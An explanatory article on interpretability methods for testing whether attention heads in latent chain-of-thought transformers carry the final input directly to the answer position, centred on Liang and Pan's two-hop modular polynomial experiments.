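# Attention heads that carry the final input to the answer position, and whether they indicate a shortcut

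## Step-by-step tasks, attention heads and the answer position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that uses attention heads to move information from one place in a text to another. In some transformers that have learned step-by-step calculation, a head carries the last number of the problem directly to the position where the model produces its answer, bypassing the positions that hold the intermediate results. This is called a final-input head. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, reported the pattern in a small model that does its intermediate work in vectors instead of words. The direct route is weak evidence that the model skips the calculation, because any genuine step-by-step method needs the last number too. It matters more what the head carries and where the rest of the calculation happens.

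### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text these are words or pieces of words, but in the arithmetic tasks below each number is one token. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (256 in Liang and Pan's model). The vector starts as a learned code for the token at that position, combined in GPT-2-style models with a code for the position.

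The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which each add their output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers use it to pass on results. Since the blocks only add to the stream, whatever the first layer writes is still there in the third unless a block in between cancels it.

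The feed-forward block works on each position separately, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying how language models work internally. So attention is the only way for information to get from one position to another within a pass through the layers. If 35 and 9 are at different positions, some attention head has to bring them together before the network can multiply them. Tracing the routes information takes between positions therefore means studying attention heads.

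After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at a position into a probability for each possible next token. The model therefore predicts the answer from the vector at a single position, the answer position. In Liang and Pan's model, this position holds a special token, [Ans], immediately before the answer.

### What one attention head does

Take one head, and write $r_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets a query $q_i = W_Q r_i$, a key $k_i = W_K r_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V r_i$. It does the same at every position. The weight with which position $i$ reads position $j$ is then

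$$\alpha_{i \to j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + m_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d} + m_{il}\right)}$$

and the head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{i \to j}\, v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point the same way, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The causal mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 when $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ when $j > i$, which makes the weight on later positions exactly zero. The index $l$ in the denominator runs over all positions. The fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, converts the head's result back to the size of the residual stream.

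The fraction is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. It also exaggerates differences between scores. If a position can read three others, with scores of 5, 1 and 1 after scaling, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where training barely changes the weights.

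A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. Two heads can put the same weight on the same token and write different things. For example, one might pass on the identity of the number 9, and another only that it is odd. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. Liang and Pan's default model has six heads, two in each of its three layers.

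The answer position attends to the final input, so information travels in the opposite direction, from the final input to the answer position. The arrow in $\alpha_{i \to j}$ follows the attention, from position $i$ to the position $j$ that it attends to. When Liang and Pan write of a route from $x_3$ to [Ans], their arrow follows the information. In their pictures of attention weights, each row is a position and each column is a position it attends to, so a final-input head appears as a bright cell in the [Ans] row and the last input's column.

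### The polynomial task

The calculations in question all have the same form. There is a running state, a series of inputs, and a fixed rule that combines the current state with the next input to give the next state:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, proposed tasks of this form as a controlled stand-in for multi-step reasoning. One of their simplest examples is parity, where the state flips between 0 and 1 each time the input is a 1. Another multiplies the state by the input and adds one, working modulo the prime 11. Liang and Pan took over this polynomial task, with 50 as their usual modulus and the first input as the starting state:

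$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} \cdot x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

"Modulo 50" means taking the remainder after dividing by 50. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 49, and the states run from 0 to 49. With the inputs 7, 12 and 9, the calculation goes as follows.

| Input | Update | State | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 7$ | none | $s_1 = 7$ | starting value |
| $x_2 = 12$ | 7 × 12 + 1 = 85 | $s_2 = 35$ | bridge state |
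| $x_3 = 9$ | 35 × 9 + 1 = 316 | $s_3 = 16$ | answer |

The final input is 9 and the answer is 16. The 35 in between is a bridge state, an intermediate value that the last step needs. Each update counts as one hop, so three inputs make two hops. A task of $n$ hops has $n+1$ inputs, of which $x_{n+1}$ is the final one, and $n-1$ bridge states, $s_2$ to $s_n$. The longest task Liang and Pan tried has 31 hops, with 32 inputs and 30 bridge states.

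The order of the inputs matters. The same three numbers in reverse, 9, 12, 7, give the states 9, 9 and 14. The last step also depends on both the bridge state and the final input. If the bridge state is 35 but the final input is 10 instead of 9, the answer is 1 instead of 16. So the 9 has to reach whatever part of the network carries out the last multiplication. A model that only returned the last number in the input would output 9, which is wrong.

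### Three ways to reach the answer

A model can answer at once, producing 16 straight after the inputs, but its limited depth makes this difficult. Cabannes and colleagues explain that a layer cannot use its own output at one position as its input at the next, so the obvious method needs one layer per update. The model could instead work out each state from scratch, which takes no extra layers but repeats a lot of work. Either way, a three-layer network has little capacity for 31 updates in a row.

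When a model writes out its steps, usually known as chain of thought, it produces the intermediate states as tokens (7, then 35) before the answer. Later positions can read the 35 like any other token, so the network has to perform only one update at a time, and the number of layers no longer limits the number of hops. Cabannes and colleagues found attention heads that fetch the right input for each written step and named them iteration heads.

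Latent thoughts fall between these two. When a language model writes, it turns the last-layer vector at the current position into a word, then uses the code for that word as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped the word in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the vector itself back in as the next input, and they call such a vector a continuous thought. The model still gets another full pass through its layers for every thought, so it gains depth much as it would by writing, but it leaves no readable record. Anyone can check written steps to see whether the model produced a 35, whereas a latent thought is a few hundred unlabeled numbers, and finding a 35 among them, if there is one, takes special tools.

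Liang and Pan trained three-layer, two-head models on the polynomial task with up to 32 inputs and averaged accuracy over all lengths. At modulus 50, accuracy was 25.8% for the model that answered at once, 44.0% for the one with latent thoughts, and 100% for the one with written steps. These averages don't give the accuracy at each length, so they don't show whether a latent-thought model carries out every step on the short tasks.

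### CODI

The latent-thought model in that comparison is trained with *CODI* (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation), a method from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025). Latent thoughts are hard to train because nobody knows what a correct one looks like, whereas written steps have a correct text to imitate. Coconut got around this by replacing the written steps with latent ones a few at a time over many stages of training. CODI instead trains one network in two roles at once.

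As teacher, the network sees a problem and learns to write out the steps and then the answer. As student, the same network, with the same weights, sees the problem, produces a fixed number of latent thoughts and learns to give the answer. A third training term pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at one chosen token, the one just before the answer:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \, \mathrm{sg}\!\left[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}\right] - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

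Here $M$ is the number of layers, $h^l$ is the vector at that token in layer $l$, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that this term can move the student's vector towards the teacher's but not the reverse. The idea is that the teacher's vector reflects the effect of all the written steps, so a student that matches it has to produce the same effect with its latent thoughts.

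Much of CODI's accuracy depends on the matching. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on GSM8k, a set of school math word problems. It solved 19.1% of them when answering at once, 44.1% with written steps and 43.7% with CODI's six latent thoughts. Without the matching term, CODI's accuracy fell to 24.5%. Latent thoughts did nearly as well as written steps on these problems, but not on the long polynomial tasks.

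Liang and Pan kept the six thoughts and gave the three training terms equal weight. For the running example, after an opening token that names the task, the two roles see these sequences:

```
Teacher:  7  12  9  [EoI]  7  35  [Ans]  16
Student:  7  12  9  [BoT]  ℓ1  ℓ2  ℓ3  ℓ4  ℓ5  ℓ6  [EoT]  [Ans]  16
```

[EoI] marks the end of the input, [BoT] and [EoT] mark the beginning and end of thought, and ℓ1 to ℓ6 are the latent thoughts. The last-layer vector at [BoT] supplies the input for ℓ1, the vector at ℓ1 supplies the input for ℓ2, and so on. In the original CODI design, a small two-layer network adjusts each vector before it goes back in. The procedure inserts [EoT] after the sixth thought, whether the task has two hops or 31, so the model does not decide when to stop. The teacher and student are matched at [Ans].

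The teacher's written steps stop at 35, one short of the answer. Shen and colleagues also left the last written step out of their training data, because a teacher with the answer in its own steps might copy it to the answer token and bypass the reasoning. When they left the last step in, accuracy on GSM8k dropped from 43.7% to 31.7%. In the polynomial task, leaving it out means that at [Ans] the teacher has the 35 right beside it but still needs the 9, which it has to get from the inputs. Since the teacher and student share every weight, a head that fetches the 9 for the teacher is also available to the student. This is inferred from the layout and has not been tested, but it could explain why the network reads the final input at [Ans] without any steps being skipped.

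The mix of training lengths may also encourage the model to copy the final input to [Ans]. For a task of $n$ hops, Liang and Pan trained on sequences of every length from one input up to $n+1$, with 2,500 examples of each length. When there is only one input, the answer is that input, since $s_1 = x_1$, so copying it to [Ans] is the right procedure.

Under the causal mask, the student's [Ans] position can attend to every earlier position, so it could get the 9 directly or through [BoT] and the latent thoughts, which can also attend to the 9. The student could also finish the calculation before the first latent thought, because the position that holds the 9 can attend to the 7 and the 12. A first-layer head that attends from [Ans] to that position can only pick up the 9, because no information from other positions has reached the residual stream there yet. In the second or third layer, a head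 with the same attention weight could be carrying either the 9 or the already computed 16.

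## How to tell that a head carries the final input to the answer

A final-input head must meet three conditions. The answer position must attend to the final input through that head, the head must carry the input's identity (that it is a 9 rather than a 10), and the model's output must depend on what the head carries. Attention maps test only the first condition, because a head can attend to the 9 and still write the same vector whatever the number is. Testing the second requires examining what the head writes. A head can also bring the 9 to [Ans] without any later block using it, so testing the third requires experiments that change the model's internal activations.

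### Where the answer position attends

An attention map shows one head's weights on one example. Liang and Pan often average the maps over a batch of examples to bring out the stable patterns, but averaging can hide differences between examples. A mean weight of 0.6 from [Ans] to the final input could come from a weight of 0.6 on every example, or from 1.0 on six examples in ten and 0 on the rest. In the second case, what the head attends to depends on the numbers in the problem.

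Cabannes and colleagues used a count instead of a mean to measure how closely attention maps matched their iteration-head pattern. They call a weight "peaky" if it is above 0.5, and their peakiness score is the average number of peaky weights in the expected places. A final-input head has only one expected place per example, so over $N$ examples the score becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\alpha^{(e)}_{\text{Ans} \to x_{n+1}} > 0.5\right]$$

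where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because a position's weights add up to 1, a peaky weight is larger than all the others put together. The steady head in the example above scores 1 and the variable one scores 0.6. The threshold has a cost, since a head with a weight of 0.45 on every example scores 0, even if the final input is by far its largest source.

Cabannes and colleagues also found that, for a given input length, the attention weights varied negligibly between examples, so their heads attended to a position regardless of which number was there. A final-input head should show the same consistency, because it has to attend to the last number whatever its value.

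A head may consistently give the final input a high attention weight and still carry nothing from it to the answer position. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with no relevant information to move often puts its weight on a token that contributes very little, such as the first one in the text, called an attention sink. If the final input were a sink, other positions would probably attend to it too, and replacing its value vector with another number's would not change the answer.

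To explain why a head attends to a token, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, subtract the average weight on the other tokens from the weight on that token and look for the smallest set of earlier components that accounts for the difference. They traced attention sinks to signals at the attended token in GPT-2 and at the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. Applied to a final-input head, the method could show whether the head attends to its target because of the target's own position code or because of something written at [Ans].

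A low attention weight doesn't rule out transport either. A blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a small model that looks up one bit in a memory. Flipping the bit at the requested address changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other bit, so the model was reading the right cell. Yet with a larger memory, attention from the last position barely concentrated on that cell for most addresses. The bit reached the output through several layers, and only patching, described below, showed which path it took.

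### What the head writes

Write $f$ for the position of the final input. The part of a head's output at [Ans] that comes from there is

$$o_f = \alpha_{\text{Ans} \to f}\; W_O W_V\, r_f .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_O W_V$ the output-value circuit, or OV circuit. Once the attention weight is fixed, the contribution depends only on $r_f$, the vector at the final input's position. In the first layer, that vector depends only on the number and its position, so for a fixed task length and attention weight the head can write at most 49 different vectors, one for each possible input. The head carries the number's identity if later blocks can distinguish these vectors. If it wrote nearly the same vector for 9 and 11, the model could not determine whether the answer to the running example was 16 or 36.

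Elhage and colleagues also tried to detect copying from the weights alone. They combined the OV circuit with the model's input codes and output layer into a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of each possible output. In a copying head, tokens tend to raise their own scores. The table's eigenvalues summarize this tendency, because a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks were copying. Elhage and colleagues don't treat the measure as proof, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens that the head attends to.

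The copying test has a more basic problem for a final-input head. It measures whether attending to a 9 makes the model more likely to output 9, but the right output is 16. A head can deliver the 9 in a form that only a later feed-forward block can use, in which case the test will show no copying. Liang and Pan describe the route as "copy-like", meaning that the number reaches the residual stream at [Ans], not that it is copied into the output.

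Probes test more directly whether the number has arrived. Liang and Pan's probe multiplies a 256-number activation by a learned matrix to get 50 scores, one for each number from 0 to 49. It has no other parts, so it can only find information that is already in a simple form. Liang and Pan train a separate probe for every combination of position, depth and target, using only examples the model answers correctly. They measure accuracy on examples the probe has not seen. Guessing at random would be right 2% of the time.

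That 2% is slightly too low as a baseline, because the answer alone reveals something about the final input. If the final input is even, the answer is odd, and if the final input is 25, the answer is either 1 or 26. Assuming all bridge states are equally common, the best guess from the answer alone would be right about 7% of the time. An accuracy of 5% at [Ans] would therefore prove little, but an accuracy of 80% could not come from the answer alone.

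A probe on the residual stream can't show which head carried the final input, because the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks. Training the probe on a single head's output would solve this problem, but no probe can show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Whether the output depends on the transport

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something uninformative. Zero-ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. This removes the number, but it also removes anything the head writes on every example, which later blocks may have come to rely on. The rest of the network then receives an activation unlike any it met in training, and accuracy can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the number. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found that zero-ablation disrupted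 the computation in Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They switched to mean-ablation:

$$h_{\text{Ans}} \leftarrow \bar{h}, \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} h^{(e)}_{\text{Ans}} .$$

Mean-ablation replaces a head's output with its average $\bar h$ over a set of reference examples, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes what varies between examples. This usually disrupts the model less than setting the output to zero, but the average is still not quite a natural output, because the average of the codes for 49 numbers may not resemble the code for any of them.

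Ablation can also miss a head that matters, because other heads may make up for the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few "name mover" heads copy the name to the last position, but removing the three main ones lowered the score gap between the right and wrong names by only 5%. Other heads, including four backup heads with similar attention patterns, then contributed more to the right name, and heads that normally lower its score did so less.

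*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) re-examines such apparent self-repair, partly on the same GPT-2 heads. One experiment applies the swap to two name movers at seven strengths, from a quarter of the standard dose to four times it. The circuit includes ten heads in later layers, which the swap can affect, and ten in earlier layers, which serve as a control because the swap can't affect them. Backups in Liang and Pan's three-layer model are limited in the same way. Ablating a second-layer head can change the behavior of only the two third-layer heads, although the other second-layer head may already have been carrying the same number.

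Several heads may jointly carry the final input to the answer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. The substitute usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy when they tied each unit of transported information to one head. They present this work as preliminary, but it is a reason to ablate all the heads that attend from [Ans] to the final input together, as well as one by one.

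Attention knockout leaves the head in place and blocks one of its connections. It sets the attention score from [Ans] to the final input to $-\infty$, just as the causal mask does for later positions, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. If a head had weights of 0.90 on the final input and 0.06 and 0.04 on two other positions, the knockout raises the last two to 0.60 and 0.40. The head then writes ten times as much from those positions, so a knockout can create unnatural activations too.

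Cabannes and colleagues ran this kind of test both ways. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked every route except the ones they expected, and fell close to chance when they blocked the expected routes. Liang and Pan blocked groups of positions in all layers and heads at once, which tests a route between positions but cannot identify which head carries the input. Even when [Ans] cannot attend to the final input at all, it can get the information through another position. For example, [EoT] can attend to the 9 and [Ans] can then attend to [EoT], so accuracy may not drop even if the model normally uses the direct route.

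### Patching activations

Activation patching avoids some of these problems by replacing an activation with one from another real example. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean problem, such as 7, 12, 9, and stores its activations, then runs the model on a corrupted version. Liang and Pan corrupt an input by doubling it modulo 50, so 9 becomes 18 and the right answer changes from 16 to 31. They then repeat the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run. If the output returns to 16, the copied activation carried information that the corrupted run lacked.

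Their measure of success is the normalized recovery, or lift:

$$\text{Lift} = \frac{\text{patched accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}} .$$

All three accuracies measure how often the model gives the clean answer. Liang and Pan keep only problems that the model solves, so clean accuracy is 100%. If corrupted accuracy is 6% and patching raises it to 53%, the lift is 0.5. The lift subtracts corrupted accuracy because the corruption doesn't always change the answer. When the bridge state times the final input is a multiple of 50, doubling the final input leaves the answer at 1. If all bridge states are equally common, this happens about 6% of the time.

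The choice of corruption also matters, because doubling always produces an even number and turns 25 into 0, which is never an input in this task. The size of the patch matters even more. After the last layer, the residual stream at [Ans] contains everything the model needs to answer, so copying the whole stream there restores the clean answer regardless of how the information got there. Copying only one head's output at [Ans] is a much more specific test.

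Path patching is narrower still, because it changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's effect on the rest of the network unchanged. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeats the method on the name task in three stages. Patching the paths from heads to the output scores identified the heads that move the name. Patching the paths into those heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, identified a second group, the inhibition heads. Patching the paths into the inhibition heads' values then identified heads that respond to the repeated name.

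For a final-input head, path patching is useful for comparing the head's direct effect on the output layer with its effect through the feed-forward blocks at [Ans]. If the head carries a number that still has to be multiplied, most of its effect should go through the feed-forward blocks, whereas the direct path may be enough if it carries a finished answer. However, path patching can only find effects along the paths researchers test, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with model size.

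### Operand, bridge state or finished answer

The final input's position can attend to the earlier inputs, so a head after the first layer that attends from [Ans] to that position may be carrying the final input 9, the bridge state 35, the finished answer 16, or some mixture of these. The attention map looks the same in each case.

Changing the 9 also changes the 16, so a head that carries either number will pass a test that corrupts only the final input. To tell the two apart, the experimenter also varies the earlier inputs and patches only what [Ans] reads from the final input's position. The experimenter runs the model on the original problem, 7, 12, 9, but gives the head at [Ans] the keys and values from the final input's position in another problem, called the donor. Everything else stays the same, so the latent thoughts still read the original vector at that position.

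Suppose the model gets the last step right with whatever numbers it receives. The output then depends on what the head carries:

| What the head carries | Donor 7, 12, 10 | Donor 7, 13, 9 | Donor 7, 13, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final input | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Bridge state | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| Finished answer | 1 | 29 | 21 |
| Nothing the model uses | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The last donor distinguishes all the cases in a single run. Its bridge state is 42 and its answer is 21. If the head carries the final input, the model combines its own 35 with the donor's 10 and outputs 1. If the head carries the bridge state, the model combines the donor's 42 with its own 9 and outputs 29. If the head carries a finished answer, the model outputs 21. A real experiment would use many such pairs and count how often each prediction is correct.

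The result is still ambiguous, because a head that carried both the bridge state and the final input, not yet multiplied, would also give 21. Problems with the same answer but different bridge states and final inputs can help distinguish the two cases. The inputs 2, 2, 3 have a bridge state of 5 and an answer of 16, which is also the answer for 7, 12, 9. A head that carries only the finished answer should write much the same vector in both problems.

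Liang and Pan run a related experiment, the state swap, on the latent thoughts. They pair problems that share the final input but have different bridge states, copy the residual stream at one latent position from one problem to the other, and count how often the model switches to the other problem's answer. A switch would mean that the final input's position alone did not determine the answer.

### A worked example: extracting one digit

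Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied both blocking and donor patching to a problem of this kind. Their model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, in that order, and outputs the requested digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. An obvious way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$ first, then divide, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points. On combinations of $N$ and $B$ held out from training, the models averaged 99.83% accuracy.

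In this task, $D$ is the last input, and its position can attend to $N$ and $B$. Probes at that position predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly after the first layer ($R^2 = 1.00$, where 1 is perfect) and $N/B^D$ nearly as well after the third ($R^2 = 0.96$). This suggested that the model computed the first stages there and passed the result on to the output. But a high probe score doesn't mean that a network has learned to compute something, because the same quantities were already substantially decodable in untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as after training.

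Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the two output positions (the answer has two digits) to the position of $D$. They set the attention scores to $-10^9$, which in practice makes the weights zero, and left all other connections unchanged. Blocking only the first layer had no effect. Blocking the first two layers lowered accuracy to 73.08%, the first three to 55.85%, and all ten to 32.06%. Blocking the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, the last eight at 91.04%, and the last nine at 35.06%. The most important attention to $D$ therefore happened in the second layer.

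The blocking experiments located the route but didn't identify what it carries. In the second layer, the output positions read what the first layer left at the position of $D$, which could be $D$ itself or $B^D$. So Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read there, leaving the residual stream at the position of $D$ unchanged. Doing this only in the second layer produced most of the effect. With donors that had a different $D$, the model gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and its original answer 25.11% of the time.

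They then patched the route in all ten layers, using three kinds of donor. Every donor's correct answer differed from the original problem's.

| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Only changing the donor's $D$ affected the output, so the route carried the last input in its raw form, even though the position also contained more advanced results. If the output positions had been reading $B^D$, a donor with a different $B$ should also have changed the output. If they had been reading a quotient or a finished answer, a different $N$ should have changed it too.

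A wider search produced similar results for the other inputs. Working backwards from the output, Darade and Thorat kept only the connections whose removal clearly hurt accuracy. The remaining network used about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still got 93.40% of answers right. In this network, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. Of the 18 connections kept in any of the three trained models, 17 were kept in all three.

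The study doesn't explain how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the calculation there may still follow something like the formula. But it clearly shows that a model can send its last input directly to the output and solve the task almost perfectly. Unlike that model, Liang and Pan's has latent thoughts and a running state, so the result can't be assumed to apply to it, though the donor method can still be used.

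### Why a push towards the answer is a poor guide

Another way to find important heads is to rank them by how strongly they push the model towards the right answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a method of this kind called LOCOS. They wanted to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer isn't a word the head can simply copy. The fact sits in one planted sentence, the "needle". For each head and each position $j$ in the text, they compute

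$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(\alpha_{i \to j}\, W_O v_j\right)$$

where $i$ is the position that produces the answer and $u_y$ is the output layer's vector for the correct token $y$. A large $\phi_j$ means that what the head brings from position $j$ directly raises the score of the correct answer. LOCOS adds up $\phi_j$ over the needle, subtracts the amount a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text would contribute on average, and averages over many questions.

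The score $\phi$ measures something that attention weights don't. Gema and colleagues give the example of two heads that read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is the name "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 and a $\phi$ of about zero, while the other has a weight of only 0.08 and a $\phi$ of 1.3, so ranking by attention would pick the wrong one.

LOCOS worked well on the task it was built for. In Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, ablating the 50 heads LOCOS ranked highest cut a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the 50 heads picked by the best existing attention-based method left it at 0.292. Ablating heads that push towards the answer from outside the needle did little damage, which suggests that the drop didn't come simply from removing heads that push towards the answer. Looking at what heads write didn't help in every model,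 though. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 or 50 heads did more damage when a version of the score that used only attention weights picked them than when LOCOS did.

The same ranking would favor a head that brings a finished 16 to [Ans] and could easily miss one that brings the 9. Suppose a first-layer head always gives the final input the same weight, and writes the vector $o(9)$ whenever that input is a 9. The correct answer still depends on the bridge state. As the bridge state runs from 0 to 49, the answer takes each of the 50 possible values exactly once. If all bridge states are equally common, the head's average push towards the correct answer is

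$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{y=0}^{49} u_y \cdot o(9),$$

which is just its average push towards all 50 numbers. Raising every number's score by the same amount doesn't help the model choose between them. The head may be indispensable and still get no credit for it. Final inputs that share a factor with 50 are a partial exception. After a final input of 10, for instance, the answer must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so a head could usefully push towards those five.

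Gema and colleagues acknowledge that LOCOS gives a low score to a head whose output helps only after a later feed-forward block has processed it. A learned linear correction for the effect of later layers doesn't solve this, because feed-forward blocks are not linear. Gema and colleagues recommend activation patching for such heads. When they tried it on two models, only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B ranked in the top ten under both patching and LOCOS. Patching is much slower, because it needs an extra run for every head and example, and it can miss heads when several do the same job.

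Ablating the top LOCOS heads also left simple addition and subtraction intact. This fits the idea that delivering numbers for a calculation is a different function from retrieving an answer, but the evidence is weak because the head ranking came from a retrieval task, not arithmetic.

### Similar kinds of heads

The heads that LOCOS is designed to find belong to a wider class called retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information (the "needle") from a long text. The original test for them, as Gema and colleagues describe it, credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model produces. A final-input head would almost always fail this test because it attends to the input, such as a 9, while the model outputs the answer, such as a 16. The test has the same problem with indirect questions. The best head's average score was 0.97 when the model could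 copy the answer from the text, but 0.03 when the model had to infer it.

Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. This depends on repetition, so problems in which no number occurs twice provide a simple test for telling a final-input head from an induction head. A final-input head should still attend to the last number in those problems. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers, because they rely on information that an earlier head has moved. A head in the first layer therefore can't be an induction head.

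Iteration heads are harder to tell apart from final-input heads, and one head could be both. When CODI's network acts as the teacher and writes out its steps, an iteration head would attend from the 7 to the 12 to produce the 35, and then from [Ans] to the 9 to produce the 16. It behaves exactly like a final-input head at [Ans], so one has to check where it attends at the earlier steps.

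## The two-hop experiments and the objections to them

Liang and Pan ran most of these tests on the two-hop task, the shortest task with a bridge state. In the running example of 7, 12 and 9, the bridge state is 35 and the answer is 16. The model can't simply be answering from memory, because it trained on at most 2,500 of the 117,649 possible problems with three inputs.

They concluded that the latent thoughts hold the 35, that the 9 travels to [Ans] separately, and that the model combines the two only at [Ans]. They call this late fusion. The evidence about the bridge state is strong. There is also good evidence that the final input takes a direct route, but very little about which attention head provides that route.

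### The bridge state in the latent thoughts

Liang and Pan looked for the 35 with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to get a probability for each number. Averaged over all layers and test problems, the bridge state had a probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the six latent thoughts, compared with 0.02 for a random guess. Linear probes gave a clearer result, detecting the bridge state at [BoT] after the second layer and then at all six thoughts, with an accuracy close to 1. So the model seems to compute the 35 before the first latent thought, and the thoughts mostly keep it available.

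To test whether the model uses the 35, Liang and Pan doubled the second input. In the running example, this turns 12 into 24, so the bridge state becomes 19 and the answer becomes 22. They then restored one activation at a time from the original problem. Restoring [BoT] after the second layer recovered all of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80%, and restoring the second in the earlier layers recovered about 70%. Restoring later thoughts recovered nothing. Corrupting the first input instead of the second gave the same pattern.

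The state swap supports the same conclusion. It copies an activation from one problem into another, for example from 7, 13, 9 (bridge state 42) into 7, 12, 9 (bridge state 35). Copying the activation at [BoT] changed the model's answer in 98.7% of pairs, and in 90.1% of pairs the new answer was that of the problem copied from, which is 29 in this example. Copying the first latent thought changed the answer in 97.5% of pairs and produced the other problem's answer in 80.1%. For the second thought, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%.

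The swap alone doesn't show whether the thoughts carry the bridge state or the finished answer. Because the two problems share a final input, the model would output 29 whether the swap moved the bridge state, 42, or the answer, 29. But the answer also depends on the 9, so if the first thought carried the answer, restoring that thought after a change to the 9 should bring back the original answer, much as it does after a change to the 12. Liang and Pan found that it never does. The thoughts therefore carry the bridge state, which doesn't depend on the 9.

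All of these results are for modulus 50. With modulus 41, which is prime, the same kind of model shows no reliable bridge state even on two hops.

### Why a single thought can be enough

Liang and Pan also used attention knockout to find where [Ans] gets the bridge state. Blocking [Ans] from attending to [BoT], all six latent thoughts and [EoT], in every layer and head, reduced accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. They then repeated the experiment with one of the eight positions left open. The table compares the results with those of the state swap.

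| Position | Swap gives the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
|---|---|---|
| [BoT] | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| ℓ2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| ℓ3 | not reported (about half of examples affected) | 94% |
| ℓ4 | not reported | 80% |
| ℓ5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| ℓ6 | 0% | 28% |
| [EoT] | 0% | 4% |

The third and fourth thoughts are each enough to keep most answers right, but restoring a later thought after a change to the 12 recovers nothing. These results are compatible because leaving one position open tests whether it holds a usable copy of the bridge state, while restoring one position tests whether its copy determines the answer when other positions hold a different number.

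Suppose we change the 12 to 24 and restore the original activation at the fourth thought only. [Ans] can now read 35 at the fourth thought, but also 19 at each of the first three. If its heads give more weight to the earlier thoughts, the model will still answer 22. The knockout avoids this conflict because the fourth thought is the only source left and it holds the right number.

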